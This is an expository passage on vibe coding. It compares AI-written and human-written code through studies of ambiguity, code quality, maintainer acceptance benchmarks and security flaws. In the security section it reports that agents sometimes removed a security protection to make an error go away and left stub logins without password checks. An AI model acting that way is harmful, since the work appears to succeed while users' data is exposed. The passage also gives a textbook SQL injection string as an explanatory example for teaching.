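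A request usually leaves a lot open. Suppose a shop owner asks for "10% off orders over €100". The owner hasn't said whether the delivery charge counts towards the €100, whether the discount applies to delivery, whether the customer keeps it after returning half the order, or whether it can be combined with a voucher. Those four yes-or-no questions allow 16 different programs, all of which fit the request.

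A simple test doesn't help much, because all 16 programs charge €180 when a customer buys €200 of books with free delivery and no voucher, and returns nothing. A better test uses €95 of books with €10 for delivery and expects a total of €105. It rules out the eight programs that count delivery towards the threshold, but somebody has to think of asking whether delivery counts before writing the test.

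Karpathy ran into this problem with MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe might never receive the credits. Karpathy wanted to match them by a permanent user ID instead. The agent's version would pass any test in which the addresses were the same.

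Human developers get vague requests too, so vagueness alone doesn't set vibe coding apart. A developer who writes the discount by hand has to choose among the 16 programs, perhaps without realizing it, and may ask the owner about returns. An agent also has to choose, and can also ask. But if it chooses without saying so and nobody reads the code, the shop will apply a returns policy that nobody has seen.

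The same request can also produce different code each time. Fowler warns that a request to improve one part of a program can therefore introduce errors in parts that should have stayed the same. Waseem and colleagues saw a similar problem when their tool regenerated one service in a larger system. It switched the login method from signed tokens to session cookies, and the services that depended on the old method began to fail.

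The variation in the code AI tools write for the same request seems to be a difference of degree. Two developers would also write different code for that request, and the same developer might write it differently a year later. People are less likely than AI tools to replace a login system by accident, but an agent that edits existing files should make that mistake less often than a tool that regenerates a whole service.

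The strongest argument for a difference in kind is that a vibe coder can produce a program nobody has ever understood. With hand-written code, somebody usually had at least a rough idea of how each part worked when they wrote it. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought this understanding, more than the text, was the real product of programming. Willison tried adding whole features without reviewing them and lost track of how the projects worked, even though he had requested every feature.

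Neural networks are a precedent for vibe coding, because nobody designs the individual numbers inside them. Karpathy has long called training them "Software 2.0", as opposed to the explicit code of "Software 1.0". Vibe coding produces what looks like Software 1.0, with named functions and readable steps, though perhaps nobody has ever followed those steps.

### The case for continuity

Developers have long shipped code they neither wrote nor read. A shop's invoice feature, for example, would probably use somebody else's PDF library, and few developers would read its thousands of lines first. They trust the library because other people maintain it and many have used it without trouble.

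AI-written code is ordinary text. A model might produce something different tomorrow, but code that a developer has already merged stays the same until somebody changes it. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Ptacek uses this point to answer people who call such code "probabilistic". He argues that the code is "knowable" even if the model is random, and that the developer only has to understand the code.

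A person can stop vibe coding at any time by reading the code. Willison suggests that someone who needs to understand a program they vibe coded ask an agent for a guided walkthrough. The code doesn't have to change when someone reads it, so the difference between vibe coding and ordinary programming can't be in the code.

Willison also notes that a hundred commits, good instructions and thorough tests used to be a sign of care, but an agent can now produce a project that looks identical in half an hour. He can't tell the two apart, even among personal projects, and now trusts software more if somebody has used it every day for two weeks.

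But the fact that people can read code doesn't mean they have read it. Ptacek tells developers to read any AI-written code that other people will depend on, so the argument supports continuity only between ordinary programming and AI-assisted development in which someone reviews the code. Willison imagines a developer going from 200 lines a day to 2,000. If careful reading covers 300 lines an hour, the daily reading grows from 40 minutes to nearly seven hours, which is more time than the developer has.

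### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions that almost nobody reads. Some enthusiasts conclude that soon nobody will need to read an agent's code either. Critics reply that a language model, unlike a compiler, does not always give the same output for the same input.

People trust compilers because the compiled program does what the source code specifies, and the critics mistakenly attribute that trust to repeatability. Two compilers can turn the same source code into quite different instructions, and programmers rarely care as long as both versions do what the code specifies. A programming language has rules that give each statement a meaning, and a compiler is supposed to preserve that meaning. (In languages such as C, the rules give some careless statements no meaning, and the compiler then guarantees nothing.) A model that always gave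 the same answer to the same request could still leave the shop's invoices exposed every time.

Compilers do make mistakes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported in 2011 that they had found more than 325 bugs. They could show that these were bugs because the rules of C define what each program should do. But no rule of English determines whether an agent makes a mistake if it counts delivery towards the €100, because the request has 16 possible meanings and so no single correct one for a translator to preserve.

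An agent with tests guarantees only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs somebody tried. If an order can cost anything from one cent to €1,000, there are 100,000 possible totals, and 100 tests cover 0.1% of them. Testing is more effective than that percentage implies, because a program that is right at €40 is probably right at €41, and a good tester will concentrate on totals close to €100. Fuzzing, which Luu favors as a default method, tries huge numbers of random inputs, but it still needs some way to recognize a wrong answer.

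A program can also pass its tests and still fall short in ways they don't measure, such as speed. In a comparison that Willison quotes, the HTML programs written against the same test suite took about 1.0 seconds to do the same job in JavaScript, 1.3 in Swift and 4.2 in Python. The languages explain part of the difference, but a test suite that checks only for correct answers would accept a slow program.

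Ptacek's essay says that AI-written code is "not Yacc output". Yacc is an old tool that takes a grammar, a precise set of rules for valid input, and generates a program to read such input. The generated code is notoriously hard to follow, and AI-written code is much more readable. But programmers don't need to read Yacc's output because they can read the grammar. A vibe coder has no equivalent of the grammar, because the request is too vague to determine what the program does, and the vibe coder doesn't read the code that does determine it.

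English is not yet the new source code in most projects, because vibe coders normally keep the generated code and ask for changes to that. A C programmer instead keeps the source code, changes it when necessary and compiles it again. Even when Willison saves the conversations behind each commit, as with one tool for the social network Bluesky, he keeps them as a record of how the code came about, not to compile them again.

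In some cases, English text is itself the program. Karpathy describes installation instructions for the AI agent OpenClaw that are a block of text the user pastes into a coding agent. The coding agent inspects the computer, follows the instructions and fixes problems along the way. The model runs the text afresh on each computer, possibly in a different way each time.

### What would close the gap

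An agent could match a compiler's guarantee if a person first wrote a formal specification. For the shop, the specification might require the site to show any invoice only to the visitor who placed the order. The agent would then write the code and a proof that it obeys this rule, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The guarantee would hold even if the agent were quite unreliable, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

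This method already works for at least one compiler. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that most of its translation steps preserve meaning, and Yang's team found no wrong translations in the parts the proofs covered.

Somebody would still have to read the specification and notice, for example, that the rule locks out the shop's own accountant. The specification would be far shorter than the program, but it would be a formal text, which is what Dijkstra thought people needed. Much of what people want from software, such as an invoice that looks professional, is also hard to specify formally.

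Easier methods close part of the gap. One co-author of *Vibe Coding in Practice* recommends describing the work with examples that a computer can run, which leaves the AI less room to misread a request. Waseem and colleagues also suggest putting measurable targets in the request, so that an agent can test whether a website is fast enough. One such target is answering half of all searches within 200 milliseconds while handling 300 requests a second.

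Better models will help too, because they are better at guessing what people want. But if the owner has never thought about returns, even a perfect model couldn't find an answer in the request. The agent has to guess or ask. If it asks and the owner decides, a person has settled that part of the program's behavior without reading any code.

### Which differences are of kind

Vibe coding differs in kind from ordinary programming because there may be nobody who has worked out even roughly what the code does. Customers have always made vague requests, and managers have always relied on code they never read, but in ordinary programming somebody between the request and the finished code has at least a rough understanding of it. This is why a contractor's customer is in a better position than a vibe coder, even though neither reads the code.

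The other differences are of degree. An agent writes more code than a person copies from Stack Overflow, its output varies more than one developer's does, and users have less reason to trust its code than a library that thousands of people have tested. Reviewed AI-assisted development also differs only in degree, since a person still reads the code.

Experience makes vibe coding harder to distinguish from ordinary programming. When Willison accepts the code for a simple web service without reading it, he still has a fairly accurate idea of what it contains because he has written software for 25 years. A beginner who accepts the same code may have no idea. Both are vibe coding in the strict sense, but the beginner's program has no developer who could predict how it works. In November 2026, Willison said on *Lenny's Podcast* that he still had trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software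 good enough for other people to use (Willison, 2026).

The distinction is hard to apply to evidence about code quality, because a project's records may show that AI wrote a line and that somebody approved it, but not whether anyone read it.

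## How AI-written code compares with code written by people

Researchers have found AI-written code to be cleaner than human code, about the same, or far more faulty. The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, but more seems to come from which human code the researchers chose and whether anyone had reviewed the code before they measured it.

Researchers comparing AI-written code with code written by people need to know who wrote each piece, which project records often don't show. They can have models write new code for the study, which makes the authorship certain, but nobody has ever used that code. Or they can search real projects for signs of AI, which gives them more realistic code but less certain authorship.

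### Functions written to order

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared four versions, one by a person and three by AI models, of each of 507,044 functions in the programming languages Python and Java. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, such as adding up an order. The human-written versions came from nearly 17,000 projects on GitHub, and each had a short description of its purpose. The researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder this description and the function's opening line, and asked them to write the rest. The third AI version came from an existing dataset made with the GPT-3.5 model of April 2023.

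Static analysis tools then checked every version, with the rules about style and documentation switched off. These are the shares of functions that drew at least one warning:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% |

People came second in both languages, behind a different model each time. Cotroneo and colleagues also average the three models, and conclude that AI does slightly better than people in Python and much worse in Java. But the Java result depends entirely on DeepSeek-Coder. The other two models average 31%, which is better than the human figure.

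It is also doubtful how much the warnings matter. Nearly half of those about human-written Python were for using parts of a program marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. The most common warning about Qwen2.5-Coder's Python, more than a third of its total, was for an input that the function never uses. This could be a real error, such as an invoice function that receives a list of refunds and never subtracts them. In Java, warnings about human code were often for complicated logic, while those about the models' code were often for leftover lines that print messages to the screen, which developers normally use for debugging.

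Nobody ran the functions to see whether they worked. The AI versions were almost seven lines shorter on average, and a function that leaves out part of the job has less code that could trigger a warning. Some of DeepSeek-Coder's answers were empty. So the table doesn't show which version is better to use, although the models did produce more functions with security warnings in both languages.

The models are also old, and few developers would now use them this way. Each had one attempt and could not see the rest of the project or run tests. A current coding agent would look up how the project handles refunds before writing anything, and would detect an empty answer.

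Programming exercises allow a closer match, because the person and the model solve the same self-contained problem. In 2025 results on Python exercises, the static analysis tool SonarQube reported fewer bugs in the models' solutions than in the human ones, and estimated that the bugs would take less work to fix. The exercises ranged from introductory problems through job interview questions to competition problems. On the competition problems, the models' solutions sometimes had structural faults that the human ones lacked. Extra training on such exercises made the most serious faults rarer but also made the models perform worse.

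These results probably favor AI, because people have little reason to make competition solutions easy to maintain. They tend to write them under time pressure and never look at them again.

### Why published code flatters people

The human-written functions in Cotroneo and colleagues' comparison may not represent ordinary developers' code. They come from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection, so it is safe to assume that people wrote them. But its makers took the code from public GitHub projects ranked by popularity. Popular projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, and many users who report bugs, so several people may have corrected a function before a researcher copies it.

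The collection also includes only functions that came with a description, and a developer who explains what a function does is probably taking more care than one who doesn't. It leaves out code that companies keep private and versions that an author threw away before publishing.

In the invented team from earlier, 8% of AI drafts and 10% of hand-written drafts had a flaw, but only 4% of hand-written changes still had one after review. A researcher who compared the AI drafts with the reviewed hand-written changes would report that AI makes twice as many mistakes as people.

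Using published code to represent human work doesn't favor people on every measure. A function in a large, mature program often has to handle many special cases, which static analysis tools penalize. This may be why more than half of the human Python functions triggered a warning even though they came from popular software. The models were also probably trained on some of these functions, since AI developers commonly use popular GitHub code as training data. The bias in favor of people should be strongest when measuring whether the code works, which Cotroneo and colleagues didn't test.

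### Finding AI code in real projects

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for developers who had said they used AI. They searched GitHub projects dated up to the end of 2025 for comments containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT", using the names of 11 AI tools.

A simple search finds a lot of irrelevant code. "Use Claude" also matches "because Claude", and a program may mention ChatGPT because it sends questions to it. The researchers used filtering rules, an AI classifier and some manual checking to reduce 44,616 files to 19,816. They then worked out which part of each file the comment referred to, since a comment above one function doesn't show whether AI wrote the next. In a sample of 100 functions they inspected, 87 seemed to be AI-generated. A few mislabeled functions will make the two groups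 look slightly more alike than they are.

The human code came from the same project and language, usually from a nearby folder, and was normally within 20% of the AI code's length. It also had to be older than the project's first known use of AI. This is a much better baseline than a collection of popular functions, because many of the comparisons will be between a developer's AI code and earlier code by the same developer or a colleague. But it doesn't match the difficulty of the tasks, which can differ greatly between two functions of 30 lines, and developers may give AI the easier one.

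CodeQL, a static analysis tool, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of the AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of the human code, a difference of 26%. Around half of the alerts in both groups were for code that has no effect, such as a value the program stores and never reads. Without those alerts, the AI code had roughly 16% fewer than the human code. The two groups were almost level on alerts that CodeQL ranks as high risk.

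On dozens of measures of size and complexity, Mao and colleagues found either no difference between AI-written and human-written code or a very small one. They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. Human-written Python classes, for example, were slightly more complex and slightly more connected to other code, with a d of about 0.1 on these measures. If complexity follows a bell curve, a d of 0.1 means that a randomly chosen human class would be more complex than a randomly chosen AI one about 53% of the time, which is too close to even to tell who wrote a class.

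Duplication differed more, with copies of other code making up about 28% of lines in the human files and 14% in the AI files. The researchers chose up to two human files for each AI file, which could by itself turn up more copies, but the gap remained when they kept only one. The tool's reliance on matching text is a better reason for caution. If a chatbot writes a second tax calculation from scratch, in different words, the tool will probably miss it, even though the duplicate creates the same maintenance problem.

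Mao and colleagues also report that AI code contains more comments than human code. That may well be true, but they found the AI code by searching for comments, so their sample would favor commented code in any case.

A developer who leaves a note saying "generated by ChatGPT" could be a conscientious one who wants colleagues to know, or one who pasted in the whole answer, note included, without reading it. The developers in the sample seem to have chosen when to use AI. About 62% of commits with AI code came in the 30 days before a release, against 69% of the human ones, which suggests that some people avoided AI when mistakes would do the most harm. They also went back to change the AI code more often than the human code over the next three months.

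Both groups consist of code that someone chose to keep, so the results are closer to the quality of shipped code than of drafts. Mao and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that developers' editing may be why the differences are smaller than in laboratory studies. But the code wasn't necessarily reviewed, since many GitHub projects have only one developer.

Other researchers train a classifier to recognize AI code by its style, which also finds AI code that developers did not disclose. This method is suitable for estimating how much people use AI, but it is riskier for comparing quality. The classifier may have learned to recognize AI code by its simplicity and repetition, in which case it would miss AI code without those traits. The sample would then make AI code look simpler and more repetitive than it is.

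### Counting problems in pull requests

CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI tools for code review, got nearly the opposite result. Its *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 pull requests to open-source projects. The 320 that AI had helped to write contained an average of 10.83 issues, and the other 150 contained 6.45. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common with AI, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

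CodeRabbit has an interest in showing that AI code needs more review, and its report ends by recommending the company's product. The result is still worth considering, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to look closely at the method.

The biggest weakness is that the average is per pull request, not per line. The AI group had 68% more issues, so if its pull requests were also 68% longer, the code would be no worse line for line. The difference would still matter to reviewers, who would have more problems to find in each pull request, but it would reflect the size of the changes rather than how well AI writes code. There is also no sign that the two groups were doing similar work. People may have used AI for new features and fixed small bugs by hand.

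CodeRabbit treated a pull request as AI-assisted if it showed some sign of AI use, and assumed that people had written the rest alone, though it admits it can't guarantee this. By late 2025 many developers were using AI without saying so, and their work would have ended up in the human group. If 30% of the "human" pull requests were really AI-assisted and had as many issues as those identified as AI-assisted, the purely human ones would average about 4.6 issues, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one. But someone who uses AI only for a line here and there probably leaves no sign of it, and may produce cleaner work than someone who lets an agent write the whole change.

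The two results can both be right. Reviewers may still correct or reject a pull request, while Mao and colleagues looked at code already in the project. Their sample also consisted largely of chatbot answers, often single functions, while a pull request with AI as a named co-author is more likely to be an agent's work. The projects, the tools and the definitions of a problem differed too, so the difference between the two results can't be taken as the effect of review.

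### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Static analysis tools can't judge whether a change fits the project, so some researchers have asked the maintainers who decide whether to accept it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, took the changes from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automatic tests for each solution. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025.

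The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing which changes came from people. Their projects had already merged all 47, yet the maintainers would now accept only 68% of them. They thought most of the others were nearly ready, and on average they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate any author could expect, and divides each model's rate by it. A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't really solve the problem, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

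The correction is less precise than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. That rate is based on only 47 changes, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%.

The human changes also had a large advantage. They were finished work, which their authors had usually improved in response to comments, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. Some maintainers may have recognized a change that their project had merged years before. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a related problem with such benchmarks. The original authors often worked out what to do in long discussions with maintainers, so the written description of a problem may leave out things the authors knew.

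METR helped the models by removing stray debugging files from their work and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which they would normally expect a developer to supply. Still, an ordinary developer's first attempt would presumably do worse than 68%, perhaps much worse. METR didn't measure that, and it warns against treating the result as a comparison of people and AI on equal terms.

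The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejected changes failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. If that pattern has continued, a rejection rate from 2025 will be a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

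### What the newest models score

Some benchmarks for the newest models specify in advance how a maintainer would judge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them reject a change and the lesser faults that would only lower their opinion of it. Automatic tests check what they can, and an AI model grades qualities such as readability. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old, broken code, because a test that passes there can't have detected the problem.

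A maintainer's standards for accepting a change can be strict. In one task, the agent had to create a single helper for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest in the old way. Users would see the same message, so the flaw would not have been included in a bug count. But if somebody later changed the helper to save warnings in a file, only the first line would be saved, so the maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the change.

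A harder version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. It has larger tasks and 43% more reasons for refusal. It also puts more weight on things a good developer would do without being told, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

Maintainers might accept half or more of Opus 5.5's changes, even though its average score is 45.5%. A change with a serious fault scores zero, and any other change loses points for lesser faults. Since no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of the attempts must be free of serious faults, and the real share is probably higher. If the acceptable changes scored 85% on average, for example, about 54% of attempts would be acceptable.

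Cognition's results table lists eight models and no human developers, so it doesn't show how people would score. Some of the human code that projects have already merged might well fail. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project made, and the checks often turned up unusual cases that the original had handled wrongly. The standard is that of an expert who has thought about one problem for a week, which few developers meet in everyday work.

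In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested late-2026 models on 100 changes to large projects that they hadn't worked on before. The typical request was about 150 words, and the typical expert solution changed 471 lines, compared with 17 in METR's human sample. The benchmark gives partial credit, but certain faults disqualify a change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts.

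The human solution scores 100% on every task, but only because Pigott adjusted the grading until it did. Nobody gave the same requests to a second group of engineers. Pigott also chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so we can learn something about those models from the results, but it would be unfair to use them to rank the models against human engineers.

Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher on one of these benchmarks than on the other, so neither score is a reliable guide to how often an ordinary company would accept its work. The scores are more useful for comparing models. Comparing models with people would require giving ordinary developers the same requests, with one attempt at each, and having maintainers judge the results without knowing who wrote them. METR suggests a more practical test, in which people and agents both respond to review and are timed on how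 long they take to produce a finished change.

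## Security flaws in AI-written and human-written software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended. Suppose the online shop has a page where staff look up invoices by surname. The program puts whatever the visitor types between quotation marks and sends the result to the database as a command:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE surname = 'Novak'`

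If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the database returns every invoice in the shop. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the database language SQL. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the typed text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. It takes about as much code as the unsafe version.

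Security is a good test of the dispute about AI code because vulnerabilities are easier to confirm than judgments about readability. Anyone can check whether a page leaks invoices by typing one line into it. Like the invoices exposed through their web addresses, this flaw doesn't show up in ordinary use. If AI tools add flaws that people miss when they don't read the code, we should find those flaws among the vulnerabilities.

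### The first experiments

The best-known figure in this debate comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which found that about 40% of 1,689 programs completed by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs and had a preview version of Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. They chose tasks in which an obvious solution could be insecure, and they checked each program only for the weakness they had in mind. The figure shows that Copilot often made well-known security mistakes on these tasks, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary Copilot code is vulnerable. Nobody gave the same 89 programs to people, so there is no human rate to compare it with.

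The rate is much lower for functions that weren't chosen to provoke security flaws. Cotroneo and colleagues compared half a million functions, using a security scanner that flagged about 8% of the Python functions from GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, 5.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.6% of the human ones. The gap was wider in Java, where the scanner flagged 3% of the human functions and between 6% and 20% of the models' functions. However, the scanner only detects suspicious patterns, and the human functions came from popular, well-maintained projects.

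*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested whether Copilot repeats developers' security mistakes. The researchers found 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a developer had written a known vulnerability. In each case, they deleted the code from that point on and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the flaw in 33% of cases and wrote the developers' eventual fix in 25%. In the rest it wrote something else, which may or may not have been secure.

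Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is less prone than people to introducing security flaws. But they tested it only in 153 places where a person had already introduced one. If other developers had continued the same files, many of them would presumably have avoided the flaw too. Copilot may also have seen some of the fixes in its training data. Pearce's team tested Copilot in situations where it was likely to fail, so neither study shows whether Copilot or people write more vulnerabilities.

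### Giving people the same task

A fairer method is to give many people the same task and let only some of them use AI. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues did this with 47 people, most of them students, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without it. The people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. On a task much like the invoice search, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without the assistant.

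That 7% is one person out of 14. When the researchers combined the tasks and allowed for differences in experience, a gap as large as the one they found would turn up by chance about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The study is reasonable evidence that the assistant of 2022 made security worse, but weaker than people often assume.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. One person asked the assistant for code to sign a message, fixed an error caused by a missing library, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. The code was insecure, but the person had checked only whether it worked.

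Among the people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure solutions also trusted it more. On a task about keeping a program inside one folder, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, while those with secure solutions gave it 1.5. People who know more about security may both trust the tool less and write better code, so this doesn't prove that trust causes flaws. The difference in confidence between people with and without the assistant is harder to explain this way, because the study assigned the assistant at random.

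Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, got a milder result with another Codex model. They had 58 students write a shopping list program in C over two weeks, and estimated that critical security bugs were at most 10% more common with AI. In the AI group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students typed themselves and 36% in suggestions they accepted. It is hard to tell from these shares whether the AI's code was safer without knowing how much of the code came from each source.

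Later experiments haven't found much of an effect either. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, including freelancers, build a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They scored each program on five common weaknesses and found no significant difference between the groups, though developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of AI but could have missed a small one.

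Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professionals on two Java tasks, such as setting up an encrypted connection to a server. Each did one task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and the other without it. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't make it significantly more secure. Only two people mentioned security in their requests, although the researchers had told everyone they would evaluate the code's security. Many believed their insecure code was safe, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues saw may have persisted despite better models.

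On this evidence, an assistant makes little difference on average to the security of code written in short tasks, though it may have done some harm in 2022. But most of these participants knew that security mattered, which a developer doing routine work may not have in mind. They also used the assistant to write only a few functions, and none of them had an agent build a whole application.

### Two hundred applications on the public internet

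In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied software built by AI agents. They searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects, nearly all of them web applications. The typical project had about 8,000 lines and took eight days from first commit to last. Of the web applications, 984 were live on the public internet, and they picked 200 of those at random.

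They use the term "vibe-coded" more loosely for these applications, because commit records can't show whether anyone read the code. Careful reading does seem unlikely in a project that grows from nothing to 8,000 lines in a week.

The researchers then ran four AI auditors on each application, which produced 11,150 reports. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI had not introduced, 2,125 possible flaws remained. Another agent traced how an attacker might exploit each one and tried harmless attacks on the live sites, which left 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers checked every remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. This count is much better evidence than a count of static analysis warnings. To check for missed flaws, two outside experts audited 20 projects without seeing the reports and found nothing that the AI auditors had overlooked.

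Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control, the kind of flaw that exposed the shop's invoices, was the most common type and appeared in 64% of applications. More than half had an injection flaw.

The share of applications with at least one flaw, 91%, would barely change even if the tools got much better. A typical vulnerable application had six flaws. If a new tool had a 50% chance of preventing each one, the application would still have at least one flaw 63 times out of 64. The average number of flaws per application, 5.9, would be a better measure of progress.

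Deng and colleagues also read the code and its history to find out how each flaw arose. In 55% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the request hadn't mentioned, such as having the server check who may see a record. Another 15% came from designs meant for a demonstration, with fake encryption or a placeholder for the access check. In 9% of cases the agent had protected one part of the program but not another, and in 8% it had removed a protection to make an error go away.

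One application's login code contains a note to add password verification later and, "for now, just log them in". Nobody added the verification, so anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user. Someone testing the login page with their own password would not have noticed the flaw.

### The missing human comparison

None of this shows that people would have done better. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, an organization that tracks web security, showing broken access control in 3.7% of applications. They warn against comparing that directly with their own 64%, because OWASP's data cover different applications and were collected with different detection methods.

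A proper comparison would need the same auditors to look for flaws in 200 small applications that people had written by hand in about a week. Those applications would probably have flaws too, since people in a hurry also put off adding password checks. Asare and colleagues cite a 2022 Synopsys report in which 81% of 2,049 codebases had at least one vulnerability. That figure isn't fairly comparable with the 91% either, because the report mainly counts known flaws in open-source components, but it does suggest that human-written software sets a low standard for security.

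### Whether newer models repeat the flaws

Deng and colleagues also tested newer models on 70 of the flaws. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked whether the flaw came back. They ran each test three times with each of eight setups. These are seven of them:

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-range model) | 25.7% |
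| Same, with a weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Same, with a stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Terra, told to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, told the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The first row doesn't show that newer models write a quarter as many vulnerabilities, because the researchers tested only places where an earlier author had failed, as in Asare and colleagues' experiment. The original agent might also have avoided some of these flaws on a second try. The researchers also looked only for the original flaw, not for new ones.

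Comparisons between the rows are safer, because every setup faced the same 70 flaws. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, without naming the flaw to avoid. The model evidently could write the secure version but often didn't unless the request implied that security mattered. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent's output mentioned the risk but the code was still insecure.

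This gives some support to people who blame careless use, since anyone can add a few words to a request. But the detailed technical requests, which a professional might be expected to write, produced the worst results. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed those instructions more literally and used less judgment. Switching from the mid-range model to the strongest one didn't help either.

### Two counts that keep appearing in the news

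Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) also finds little improvement. The company, which sells security testing, gave 11 new models 80 coding tasks in its latest round. Each task can be solved securely or insecurely, according to Security Today's article on the previous report, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The average pass rate was 56%, against 55% in the first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode published the results in July 2026, so they don't cover models released that autumn.

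The finding that 44% of AI code is insecure applies only to this set of tests, because the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection and 87% of those for encryption methods, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code, and 12% for a similar attack on a program's logs. The average pass rate would have been about 85% with only the first two types of test and about 14% with only the last two.

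Veracode's averages for general-purpose models (52%) and coding models (51%) can't combine to make its main average of 56%, so the figures presumably cover different groups of models. More importantly, Veracode gives no pass rate for human developers. It notes that the worst-scoring flaws depend on how data moves through the rest of a program, and a person who saw only a small piece of it might fail those tests too.

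Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts flaws that AI tools have introduced into real software. It goes through public security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each flaw and traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit carries the signature of an AI tool, a language model checks whether the AI's code caused the flaw. By 24 March 2026, the project had found 78 vulnerabilities caused by AI-written code among 46,831 advisories. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026).

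The 0.2% figure probably understates the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix and many developers remove the AI signatures. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, 2026) that the count is a lower bound and that the remaining cases weren't necessarily human-written. Zhao cited OpenClaw, which seems to be largely vibe-coded. It had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20.

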